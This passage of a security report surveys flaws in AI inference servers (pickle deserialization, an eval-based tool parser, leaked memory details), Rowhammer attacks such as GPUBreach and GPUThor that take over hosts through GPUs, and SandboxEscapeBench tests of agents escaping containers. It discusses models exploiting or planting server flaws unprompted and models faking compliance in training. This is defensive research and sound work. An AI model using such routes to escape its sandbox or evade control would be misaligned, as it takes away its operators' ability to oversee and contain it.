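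Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. This count is weak evidence of how many servers an attacker could have taken over, because Oligo searched for a greeting that any program using the ZeroMQ library sends, and many of those programs have nothing to do with AI.

SGLang continued to have security problems with pickle through 2026. Between March and July, CERT/CC published notes on thirteen flaws in it. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* describes the first two in detail. One was in a module for generating images and video, and the other was in a module that runs part of a model's work separately. Both modules listened on every network interface and unpickled any data they received. Orca scored each flaw at 9.8 but noted that a default text-only server runs neither module.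 It also counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that unpickle data. The maintainers answered neither Orca nor CERT/CC, and Orca published before a fix existed. CERT/CC has since listed version 0.5.10 as the fix.

During the months of silence, CERT/CC wrote its own patch. One part made the image module accept connections only from the machine it runs on. The other switched messages to msgpack but kept pickle as a fallback for messages that msgpack could not read. Orca points out that msgpack cannot read an attacker's pickle, which would therefore go to the fallback, so the second part alone would not have stopped an attack.

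Two reports differ on whether another flaw, CVE-2026-7301, is exposed by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes the vulnerable connection as open to the internet by default. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the finder's own report, explains more precisely that the code accepts only local connections by default, but every serving example in the official installation guide changes this to accept connections from anywhere. Operators who copy the guide therefore end up with the open connection that CERT/CC describes.

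By mid-July SGLang's developers had started moving from pickle to msgpack. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that pickle was still the default, and that another open connection, in an optional backup system, had no patch (CVE-2026-14890). Operators could set `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false and keep the service off untrusted networks.

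Other projects have had similar flaws. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports that LMDeploy checked whether each message was of the expected type only after pickle had finished, by which time any hidden code had already run. Version 0.16.0 fixes this. Lutra Security's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) reports that KTransformers, up to version 0.6.3, has the same kind of open connection that reads pickle data.

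Removing pickle does not by itself make a worker link safe. llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on personal computers and small servers, is written in C and C++ and has an optional service that spreads a model over several machines. Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* describes how that service skipped its memory limit checks in one special case, which let anyone able to connect read and write the process's memory. Build b8492 fixed that flaw. In November 2026 VulnCheck disclosed another special case in which the same service skipped a limit check. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, gives its severity as 9.8 and the fixed build as b12658. Both flaws lay in how the receiver handled messages that carried only data.

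### Data from clients and model files

Some servers let a client send a prompt as *embeddings* instead of text. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. vLLM loaded these lists with PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks. The lists can be in a "sparse" form, which stores only the non-zero numbers and their positions. If a position is outside the list's bounds, the server can write to memory it should not change.

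PyTorch, a library that vLLM depends on, used to check those positions, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default, and vLLM did not add one of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists the consequences as a crash and possibly remote code execution, and rates the severity at 8.8. The flaw affects vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1.

vLLM's later protection had a gap. It switched PyTorch's check on before loading a client's numbers and restored the old setting afterwards, but that setting applied to the whole process. If two requests arrived together, one could switch the check off while the other was still loading. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* lists versions from 0.20.2rc0 as affected, only where the operator has enabled prompt embeddings, and 0.26.0 as fixed.

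SGLang tried to make pickle safe for one kind of client data by blocking functions known to be dangerous, but the list was incomplete, and attackers could use a function it omitted (CVE-2026-15969). Antigravity's sandbox profile on macOS had the same weakness. CERT/CC disclosed the SGLang flaw on 30 July 2026 with five others. One of the five let a client give an internal address as the location of an image, which made the server fetch data from private services for the client (CVE-2026-15974). None of the six flaws had a patch at the time.

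Model files pose a different kind of risk because the operator chooses to load them. A downloaded model may include Python code for an unusual design, and vLLM operators can refuse such code with the `trust_remote_code` setting. For a time, vLLM ran a module named in the model's configuration during start-up regardless of this setting, as Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* describes (CVE-2026-22807).

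After a repair, two vLLM files that support particular models still had the setting hard-coded to "true". NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* lists version 0.18.0 as the fix. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* apparently covers the same two files and describes the problem as an incomplete fix of two earlier flaws. If so, one mistake has two CVE numbers, and counting CVEs would overstate the number of flaws in vLLM.

vLLM's developers wrote another of its checks on model files as an assertion, a statement normally used for debugging, which Python ignores in optimised mode. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an operator who used that mode and loaded a malicious model would have run the attacker's code. Version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw.

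A file that seems to contain only weights can carry a program. For one older type of weight file, SGLang would fall back to pickle, which can run code while loading a file (CVE-2026-15976). Malicious code can also be in the chat template, a short script stored with the model that arranges a conversation into the layout the model expects. secualive.jp's *SGLangにおける複数の脆弱性* reports that one SGLang function ran this script without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run any code (CVE-2026-5760).

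### Leaked memory details

Triton is Nvidia's general-purpose inference server. It hands each request to a backend, a component for one type of model. Its Python backend has two processes, one that handles requests and one that runs the model's code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write and that any program can find by its name.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* shows how two minor mistakes could be combined to take over the server. If a client sent a very large request, Triton could return an error message containing the full name of the backend's private shared memory region. Triton also lets clients put data in a shared memory region and give the server the region's name, which avoids sending large inputs over the network. It didn't check whether the named region belonged to the client or the backend, so a client with the leaked name could read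 and change the backend's private memory through ordinary requests.

The design's only protection was the secrecy of the name. Wiz describes ways to get from learning the name to running code but withheld the details. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia fixed them in version 25.07 of both Triton and the Python backend, released on 4 August. Operators who serve no Python models may still need the update, because several other backends use the Python backend internally.

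BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* gives the three CVEs scores of 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9. None reaches the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0, although Wiz considers the chain critical. A team that patches by individual score could easily put off fixing the chain. Another fix followed in version 25.08. Until then, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) records, an attacker who identified the Python backend's shared memory could still corrupt it and perhaps crash the server. According to Wiz, Nvidia also advises operators to restrict Triton's logging and shared-memory functions to authorised users.

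vLLM had a similar leak in 2026. When a client sent an invalid image, the image library's error message went back to the client with a memory address in it. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that attackers have to guess where things are. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that the leak cut the guesses from four billion to about eight. Together with a memory error in a video decoder that vLLM uses, this could let an attacker run code on a server for video models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default installation requires no login and that setting an API key does not prevent the attack. Version 0.14.1 fixes the leak.

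Both chains began when an inference server sent strangers an error message written for developers. Logging the details privately and sending the client a generic error would have stopped each chain at its first step.

Two of SGLang's July flaws leaked data in a single step. One gave out API keys when the operator had set only an administrator key (CVE-2026-15977). In the other, a server with no keys set would broadcast the model's entire weights to an outsider who requested them (CVE-2026-15978). That transfer used SGLang's normal mechanism for copying weights between machines, so a monitor watching for unfamiliar programs would probably have missed it.

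### Parsers that execute model output

A model requests a tool by writing text in a format it learned in training. The inference server finds that text in the reply and converts each argument to the right type, such as a number or a list. In July 2025 vLLM's developers added a parser for Qwen3 Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. When the parser did not recognise an argument's type, it passed the text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

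CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw* lists three conditions for this flaw, CVE-2025-9141: the operator had turned on tool calling, the operator had selected this parser, and the argument's type was missing or unrecognized. If the advisory is right, Kane overstates the problem in writing that "almost every" argument went to `eval`. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.0 and has a severity score of 8.8. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates both the disclosure and the fix, version 0.10.1.1, to 20 August 2025.

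An automatic review by Google's Gemini had flagged the code as a critical security problem, but vLLM's lead maintainer merged it anyway, "to unblock model usage". Kane gives the project some credit in the discussion under *LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines*, having found only one such flaw in the released code, which the developers fixed after about a month.

The parser's developers seem to have treated the model as part of the server, but the model's text is untrusted input, and at least three of the attackers a designer has to consider can influence it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a user with a login gets the model to put code into a tool argument. A third party could try the same by planting text in a file or web page that an agent reads. The model could also write the code on its own, which is what concerns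 Kane.

In all these cases the dangerous text takes effect before it reaches the agent's sandbox, because the inference server parses the reply before the harness receives it. Kane suggests that a model could also save a working sequence in a file name or URL, and that another agent might then trigger the flaw on its own server just by listing the directory.

There is little evidence for the last scenario. CVE-2025-9141 shows that a server could execute its model's output, but there seems to be no public report of a model using such a flaw unprompted. Kane rates the chance that a model would find and exploit one as "Somewhat likely? I'm unsure", and thinks finding the flaw would be harder than producing the tokens to exploit it. A model that can read vLLM's public source code has a good place to start looking. Kane also worries that models that write or tune inference servers could plant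 a flaw instead of finding one.

More parser bugs are likely because vLLM supports over 200 model designs, many with their own format for tool calls and reasoning. In one case Kane cites, a model quoted the marker that opens a block of reasoning while discussing it with a user, and vLLM treated the rest of the answer as reasoning. This did no harm, but the server had treated quoted text as an instruction. One commenter on Kane's essay replied that computer scientists know well how to write safe parsers. Kane agreed but noted that parsers keep causing vulnerabilities.

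### Generating on one machine and parsing on another

Kane proposes running the GPUs and the parser on separate computers. The GPU machine would output only *logits*, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. A second machine would pick the token, build the text and parse it. An attacker who exploited a flaw like CVE-2025-9141 would then control a machine that has neither the weights nor the GPUs.

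Sending logits uses a lot of bandwidth and adds delay. For a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, each generated token means 300 kilobytes of traffic. A busy server producing 5,000 tokens a second would send 1.5 gigabytes a second. Every token would also add a network round trip, because the GPU machine couldn't start the next token until the second machine had selected the current one.

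To send less data, the GPU machine could pick the tokens itself and send only their ID numbers, a few bytes each. Another machine would still convert them to text and search for tool calls, the step where CVE-2025-9141 occurred. This design seems better for most operators, though it leaves more code on the machine that holds the weights. It fits poorly with servers that force replies into a set format such as JSON, because they must work out which tokens the format allows before picking each one.

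Nobody seems to have published measurements of either version, so it is unknown how much they would slow inference. Large providers may already do something close to the less demanding version, since they often run the public interface on different machines from the GPUs. The split also creates a new link between machines. If the GPU machine unpickled data from the parsing machine, an attacker who controlled the parsing machine could use the link to reach the weights. The parsing machine would still see every user's conversations.

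*Guillotine* (2025) also treats the model as a possible threat and proposes a new class of hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to contain a malicious one. The paper argues that training a model to behave well is not enough, partly because a model can fake compliance during training, and that operators need to sandbox the model while it runs.

### Matching defences to flaws

No single measure covers the whole path of a request:

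| Defence | Worker messages | Client data and model files | Leaked memory details | Parsers that run model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats that cannot carry code | Stop pickle attacks, but not memory errors | Stop code hidden in weight files, but not malformed numbers | No effect | Stop it if the parser treats every argument as data |
| Authenticated private links between workers | Stop outsiders | No effect | No effect | No effect |
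| No public listener | Stops outsiders | Stops outsiders' requests, but not bad model files | Stops outsiders | No effect on permitted users or planted text |
| Low privileges | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Fast patching | Stops known flaws | Stops known flaws | Stops known flaws | Stops known flaws |

Closing the public listener probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it takes little work and would have kept outsiders away from nearly every worker link described by Oligo, Orca and Antiproof. Oligo recommends binding each connection to a specific network interface and adding an HMAC or encryption. But an agent's sandbox often has a permitted route to the inference server, since the harness may run inside the sandbox. If that route reaches the whole machine and not just the port for prompts, the agent is inside the firewall.

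Running an inference server with low privileges helps less than it does for most software, because the server has to read the weights and use the GPUs, and an attacker who controls it can do both. An operator can still deny the server access to the rest of the machine, withhold credentials for other systems, and stop it from opening outgoing connections. Blocking those connections makes stolen weights harder to move.

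SGLang had no patch for several of the 2026 flaws when CERT/CC made them public. Many of those flaws were in optional modules that operators could switch off, but others were in options that people had a reason to turn on. Antiproof found that SGLang's documentation recommended one of the vulnerable options for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, two widely used open models.

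## Laboratory attacks on GPU memory

Most of the flaws described so far were software mistakes that a new version could fix, but Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips. An attacker repeatedly reads certain memory locations until bits change in adjacent memory. To start, the attacker needs only permission to run a program on the GPU, not a bug in the kernel, the driver or the container. An agent that trains or tests models usually has that permission, while one whose shell runs on a machine without a GPU does not.

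The results below come from researchers who attacked their own machines, or rented ones that they controlled.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

DRAM, the usual type of computer memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds for the GDDR6 memory in many GPUs. Activating a row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If an attacker activates one row often enough before the neighbouring rows' next refresh, some of their bits flip.

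Researchers first described this in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Chip makers responded by building Target Row Refresh (TRR) into the memory, which looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours an extra time. TRR can track only a few rows at once, so attackers also activate many *decoy* rows to make it miss the row doing the damage.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto extended the attack to the memory of separate graphics cards. They flipped bits in the stored weights of machine-learning models, which made the models less accurate.

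Every security barrier in a computer depends on values in memory staying the same until a program writes to them, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. A container's system-call filter doesn't stop the attack, because a program already running on the GPU can read its own memory without making a system call.

### Page tables

Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones with a *page table*. Each entry contains some flags and the number of a page frame, a block of physical memory. One flag indicates whether the block is in the GPU's memory or the host's. Each process has its own table listing only the blocks it may use, which keeps one user's program out of another's data. Nvidia GPUs store these tables in memory that Rowhammer can corrupt.

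A flipped bit in a frame number makes one of the attacker's own addresses lead to a different block of memory. Frame numbers count in units of 4 KB, so flipping one bit moves the destination by 4 KB times a power of two. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 34 flips in six memory banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. Nine were in useful positions and would move the destination by 16 MB to 32 GB.

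An address that points to another user's data already leaks something, but the researchers aimed for a block that held more of the attacker's page table. A program that can write to its own page table can point its addresses at any memory, including other users' data. The GPU still checks every access against the table, but the attacker now controls what the table contains.

This required some control over where the driver put page tables. The driver initially keeps them in a separate region from users' data, but when that region fills up, it takes more memory from the pool that holds the data. An attacker's data can then sit in rows beside a page table. Finding each usable bit flip took about three hours. After that, gaining access to all of the GPU's memory took less than 20 seconds.

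With this access the team stole secret keys from Nvidia's library for post-quantum cryptography, which keeps each key in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. It recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. It also copied weights from a running language model. In another test the team changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, which reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Checking the models' weights would not have revealed this attack, because it changed only the library's code.

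### From the GPU to the host

A GPU can read and write host memory without going through the host's processor. Without an IOMMU to limit this, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can point them at the host's kernel. Two other teams did so in 2026, with attacks named GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, which Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes as the default BIOS setting.

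GPUBreach took control of the host with the IOMMU on. An IOMMU has to leave the GPU access to some host memory, because the GPU and its driver exchange messages there. Normally only the GPU's management processor and memory unit write the GPU's side of these messages, and the driver acted on many of them without checking. One field gave the number of pieces of a message to copy. Too large a number made the driver copy past the end of its buffer and overwrite other kernel data. The researchers used this to gain full administrator rights.

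The IOMMU worked as designed, but the driver failed because it handled the messages as if only trusted parts of the GPU could have written them. In the coding-agent escapes that Pillar reported, a privileged program outside the barrier likewise acted on something the attacker could change. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used unchecked data from the GPU. Their remedy is to copy each message to memory the GPU cannot reach and check the copy before using it.

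The researchers tested the attack with ECC, the memory's error correction, turned off, and assumed that the attacker had already learned certain kernel addresses by another method. But the driver flaw was not specific to the A6000. The attack worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and on two other GPUs when the team simulated the bit flips. The team told Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. That reply is not evidence that a later driver fixes the flaw.

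GPUBreach concerns workstations and containers. If an operator passes a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the driver runs in the guest's kernel, so the same attack should give the attacker control of the guest but not the physical host. The attacker would need another flaw to reach the host.

### Five attacks on the RTX A6000

The four attacks so far produced few flips. The fifth, which Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, published in August 2026, produced far more:

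| Attack | Flips per GB, ECC off | Most serious result | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Less accurate models | Not relevant |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | On |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with ECC on | On for one type of error, off for the other |

GPUThor's higher activation rate explains most of the jump. GDDR6 receives a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds, and each command refreshes some of the rows. Any given row is refreshed every 32 milliseconds, which spans roughly 16,800 of these intervals. GPUHammer activated its attacking row once per interval, or about 16,800 times between refreshes. On the cards tested for GPUThor, the most sensitive bits flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. GPUHammer therefore only just exceeded the threshold,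 and most cells would not have flipped. GPUThor averages 6.6 activations per interval, or about 110,000 in the same 32 milliseconds.

Earlier teams had trouble activating rows faster because a GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues worked out which requests the GPU merges. They also found that TRR seems to act in only about one of every 72 intervals, whereas earlier work had assumed it acts in every one. This left long stretches in which the attack could continue without TRR acting.

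The figures in the table come from different papers, and the tests differed in length. The GPUBreach team spent three hours on each memory bank, for example, and the GPUThor team spent 24. In a fairer comparison, the GPUThor team ran its own attack and GPUHammer on the same A6000 for the same time. GPUHammer produced 22 flips and GPUThor produced 57,247, or about 2,600 times as many, whereas the figures in the table give a ratio of over 7,000.

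The ratio of 23,500 often given in news reports is even less meaningful, because it compares flips caused by GPUThor on an RTX A5000 with flips caused by GPUHammer on an A6000. When both attacks ran on the A5000, GPUThor caused 143 times as many flips. The A5000 was much more prone to flips than the A6000. GPUHammer's method could take over a machine with an A5000 in 6.9 minutes and one with an A6000 in 21.9 hours. With ECC off, GPUThor cut both times to about a minute.

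All the GPUThor rates are extrapolated from four memory banks per card, about one per cent of the A6000's memory. The team appears to have tested one card of each model, so nobody knows how much two A6000s might differ.

### How ECC failed

ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU detect whether data has changed. These cards store one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data, which can correct a single flipped bit and detect two. In July 2025 Nvidia advised customers to turn ECC on, citing GPUHammer's finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

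This was correct for the GPU attacks known at the time, but there were reasons to doubt that it would last. A month later, *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented Rowhammer attacks on servers whose ordinary DDR4 memory had ECC. ECC protected GPUs mainly because the known GPU attacks caused so few bit flips that two or three rarely fell in the same 16 bytes.

GPUThor caused enough flips for this to happen. With ECC off, the team counted how many groups of 16 bytes contained more than one flip:

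| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

These 387 double and two triple flips occurred with ECC off, so they indicate what ECC would have had to handle. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly presents them as errors that occurred with ECC on. Of the four cards, the team owned only the A6000. The other three were in the cloud, and the provider did not let customers turn ECC on.

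On the A6000 with ECC on, the team spent about a day on each of four banks and caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one an hour. The Hacker News reports one every two hours, but that figure is based on less data, a run on a single bank that produced 11 errors.

The same test produced one triple flip that ECC missed. Three flips can leave the ECC bits looking the same as they would after one flip somewhere else. The GPU then "corrects" that other bit, adding a fourth error, and records a successful repair without crashing. The damage was in a position that an attacker could use in a page table, and the team used it with the GPUBreach method to take control of the host even with the IOMMU on. This is the most worrying result in the paper, but it depends on one triple flip in one card.

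ECC detects double flips, but the GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. Those programs could still use the corrupted data, so an attacker could do more than crash the GPU. The designers seem to have assumed that stopping the GPU soon after an error was good enough. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions that an attacker could use. Ten milliseconds was too short for the full GPUBreach method, so this version took control of the host only with the IOMMU off.

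ECC still made the attack much slower. The whole attack on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes with ECC off. With ECC on, the team needed about four days to find usable errors without crashing the card, and then less than two minutes to exploit one. The team showed that GPUThor gives control of the host with ECC enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web writes that it does so on all four cards.

### Crashing a GPU on purpose

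On these four cards, an attacker who only wants to disrupt other people's work can use any error that ECC detects but cannot correct, wherever it occurs in memory. Such an error ends every program on the GPU, and nobody can use the card until someone resets it. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes.

Suppose the attacker needs an hour of hammering to cause one fatal error, and recovery takes 20 minutes. Each cycle then lasts 80 minutes, and the GPU is unavailable for 20 of them:

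unavailable share = recovery time ÷ (attack time + recovery time) = 20 ÷ (60 + 20) = 25%

Lin and colleagues use a slightly shorter recovery time, 0.3 hours, and calculate 22.7 per cent downtime, or about five and a half hours a day. They estimate that the A5000 would suffer a fatal error every 20 minutes. With a 20-minute recovery, that card would be unavailable half the time.

The calculation assumes that the attacker gets back onto the same GPU as soon as it recovers. A cloud customer might get a different machine, and an operator who notices that the same account was active before every crash can close the account. The assumption is more realistic for an agent on a dedicated machine if the harness restarts failed jobs automatically. The figure also leaves out the work other users lose in each crash, which may matter more to them than the wait if they were training a model and had not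 saved it recently.

A long attack would also use up the card's spare memory rows. After each fatal error, the GPU replaces the damaged row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and the ninth error in a bank flags the card as defective. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to get a free replacement under warranty. In a cloud, the flag would more likely lead the operator to remove the card.

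### Nvidia's reply

According to The Next Web, Nvidia issued its new notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the paper came out. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarises the notice for its members. Nvidia still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as sufficient. It tells operators to turn on the IOMMU and confirm that it is working, to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how they share GPUs. It recommends its data-centre products for situations that need more assurance.

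Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or "substantially limit" the route to the host. This is right for GDDRHammer, GeForge and the double-flip version of GPUThor. It overstates the protection against GPUBreach and the triple-flip version of GPUThor, which both succeeded with the IOMMU on. For those attacks, the driver must also treat what the GPU writes as untrusted. According to OSG, a driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the hardware. An update could still close the route GPUBreach used to reach the host.

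The problem has no CVE, so a team that relies on CVE scans would miss it. OSG instead asks its members to list their GPU models and memory types, and to start with shared systems and those that run users' own GPU programs.

### Data-centre GPUs

The largest AI systems mostly use GPUs with HBM, a type of memory made of stacked chips. None of the five attacks has flipped bits in HBM. The GPUThor team tried its patterns on an Nvidia A30 with HBM2 and saw no flips. According to CyberInsider (2026), Nvidia also reports no flips on the HBM2e devices tested with the same patterns.

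These negative results apply only to one set of patterns, which the team had tuned to the TRR in one generation of GDDR6. Lin and colleagues say the cards without flips may have a different TRR that needs a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable at all. Memory type alone is also a poor predictor of flips. The team saw none on the A10, which has GDDR6 and belongs to the same chip family as the A6000, or on several newer cards from Nvidia's Ada generation.

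The Next Web discusses the A100, an older data-centre GPU that companies used to train many models. According to the paper, the card can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder to crash other users' work. However, its ECC is no stronger, so a triple flip could still get through if someone managed to cause one. The team did not produce one. The newest memory types, HBM3 and GDDR7, add error correction inside the chip, but researchers have already flipped bits in ordinary DDR5 memory with that feature.

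For now, the absence of flips on HBM cards is some evidence that they are safe from Rowhammer, but GPUHammer's history shows that a defense can hold only until a better attack appears. A year before GPUThor, ECC had also stopped every known attack. There is direct evidence that the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 are vulnerable.

### Leftover data and side channels

Users who share a GPU can also learn about each other without changing any bits. The simplest leak occurs when one program finishes and the next receives the same memory with the old data still in it. In 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf's *LeftoverLocals* showed that a program could recover a language model's responses this way from local memory, a small, fast type of GPU memory. The fix is to clear memory before anyone else can use it.

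Nvidia's software clears the main GPU memory that programs release, as Lin and colleagues observed in the GPUBreach work. This clearing helped their attack on cryptographic keys. They had already gained access to all of the GPU's memory and filled the free parts with a pattern. After the victim's program ran, the cleared blocks stood out from the pattern, so the researchers knew where to look for the next key. Clearing still protects against an ordinary user, who cannot read the whole memory.

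The GPUBreach attack also relied on two side channels to determine when to act. Any program on the GPU could check how much memory was free, and a sudden drop showed that the victim had started work. Small delays revealed when the driver created a new page table. Neither side channel exposed secrets directly.

Other studies have extracted secrets through side channels alone. *Leaky DNN* (2020) recovered details of a neural network from the way a GPU switches between users' programs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) found leaks between the GPUs of one machine, and *NVBleed* (2025) found leaks through the links that connect Nvidia GPUs. The last two matter to operators who give each tenant a separate GPU in a shared machine, because the tenants may still share the links.

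Refresh Management, a newer defence against Rowhammer in some memory, gives heavily used rows extra refresh time, but it can also leak some information about memory use. In *Not so refreshing* (2025), Nazaraliyev and colleagues used it to attack GPUs. The GPUThor team still recommends it against Rowhammer. Such a leak is a smaller problem than losing control of the host, though a tenant with valuable model weights may disagree.

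### Choosing among the defences

ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory, about 3 GB on an A6000, and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. Some cloud companies leave it off for this reason. GPUBreach found two that left it off by default on cards like those in the tests. ECC still seems worth using wherever strangers' code or an agent's code runs on the GPU, since it turned a one-minute attack into one that took days and required much more skill.

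An administrator can also watch ECC's count of corrected errors, where a sudden rise is a likely sign of hammering. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops. The triple flip that did the most damage appeared in the log as an ordinary corrected error. An alarm therefore has to go off during the early rise, and a person or program has to stop the job before the attacker finishes searching.

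Partitioning a GPU between tenants gives uncertain protection. Nvidia offers two main methods. Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on one GPU at once, and GPUBreach works under it. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available mostly on data-centre models, divides the card's hardware into separate parts. The GPUBreach paper lists the effects of MIG and Nvidia's confidential computing on the attack as unknown. To stop Rowhammer, a partition would have to keep each tenant's memory rows physically away from other tenants' rows and from all page tables. Other researchers have found side channels that weaken MIG's isolation.

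Giving each tenant a whole GPU prevents one tenant from flipping another's bits or crashing another's jobs on the same card. It costs more, especially for small jobs that leave most of a GPU idle. It also does not protect the machine from its only tenant, which is the danger when an agent works on its owner's workstation. In that case the operator also needs a virtual machine around the GPU.

Changes to the driver could help without new hardware. Nvidia could keep page tables permanently apart from users' data, or put them in unpredictable places. It could also restrict the small memory pages that the attack uses, but GPUBreach estimates that this could make some transfers between GPU and host up to 256 times slower. Having the driver check every message from the GPU seems to offer the most protection for the effort. This would leave GPU memory open to attack, but it would close the route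 to the host that works with the IOMMU on. It would also protect the host against a GPU compromised by other means.

A complete fix has to come from the memory. Chips could count the activations of each row and refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip, or GPUs could use a stronger code that detects any change to a page table. According to GPUThor, nobody has yet measured the overhead of most of these methods on a GPU. Owners of the four affected cards will not get these protections. The GPUThor team planned to publish its attack code on 15 November 2026.

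## Controlled tests of whether agents can escape

Skilled people found most of the flaws described so far, sometimes with AI doing part of the work. Controlled tests measure whether agents can get out of a sandbox with little or no help. Most published tests measure *ability*, which is how often an agent gets out when it is trying to. Evaluators test this by telling the agent to escape. Other tests measure *inclination*, which is how often an agent tries to get out when nobody has asked it to. For these, evaluators give the agent an ordinary task and put something useful behind a weak barrier.

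### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks that first appeared in March 2026. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In each task, the agent has a shell inside a container with a deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, whose disk holds a file containing a secret text, the "flag". An agent that reads the flag has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, a setup AISI calls a "sandbox-within-a-sandbox".

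The prompt tells the agent that it is in a container, that it may do anything needed to get out, and where the flag is. It does not reveal the weakness. In most tasks the agent has full administrator rights inside the container, and nobody monitors it.

Four tasks involve Kubernetes. Eight involve the container software and its settings, for example giving a container access to Docker's control connection, the same mistake Pillar found in coding tools. The other six involve the host's kernel, and one of them uses Dirty Cow. Every weakness was already public, with published attacks that a model may have seen in training. Success therefore shows that an agent can recognise and use a known weakness, but not that it can discover a new one.

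A security expert rated the tasks by difficulty, and two others checked the ratings:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Kind of weakness | Expert's estimated time | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious configuration mistake | Under 10 minutes | Nearly every run |
| 2 | 3 | Well-known technique | 10–30 minutes | Nearly every run |
| 3 | 7 | Specific flaw or several steps | 30 minutes–2 hours | 40% of runs |
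| 4 | 2 | Complex flaw that needs research | 30–60 minutes | None |
| 5 | 3 | Kernel flaw or advanced runtime flaw | 1–2 hours | None |

Each model had five runs per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. Overall, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, in 16 per cent.

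Marchand and colleagues also give Opus 4.5's result as 56 per cent, but the results by difficulty fit the lower figure. Opus 4.5 succeeded in all 30 runs at levels 1 and 2, 14 of the 35 at level 3 and none of the other 25, for a total of 44 out of 90, or 49 per cent. The higher figure may be the share of tasks that it solved at least once, since 10 out of 18 is 56 per cent.

The benchmark was hard for only a few weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five tries. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. All four newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit, so the improvement reflects the higher limit as well as better models. The paper has no results for models newer than GPT-5.5.

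Many of the newer models' failures were crashes. An agent trying a destructive attack would break the container or the virtual machine and lose its own access:

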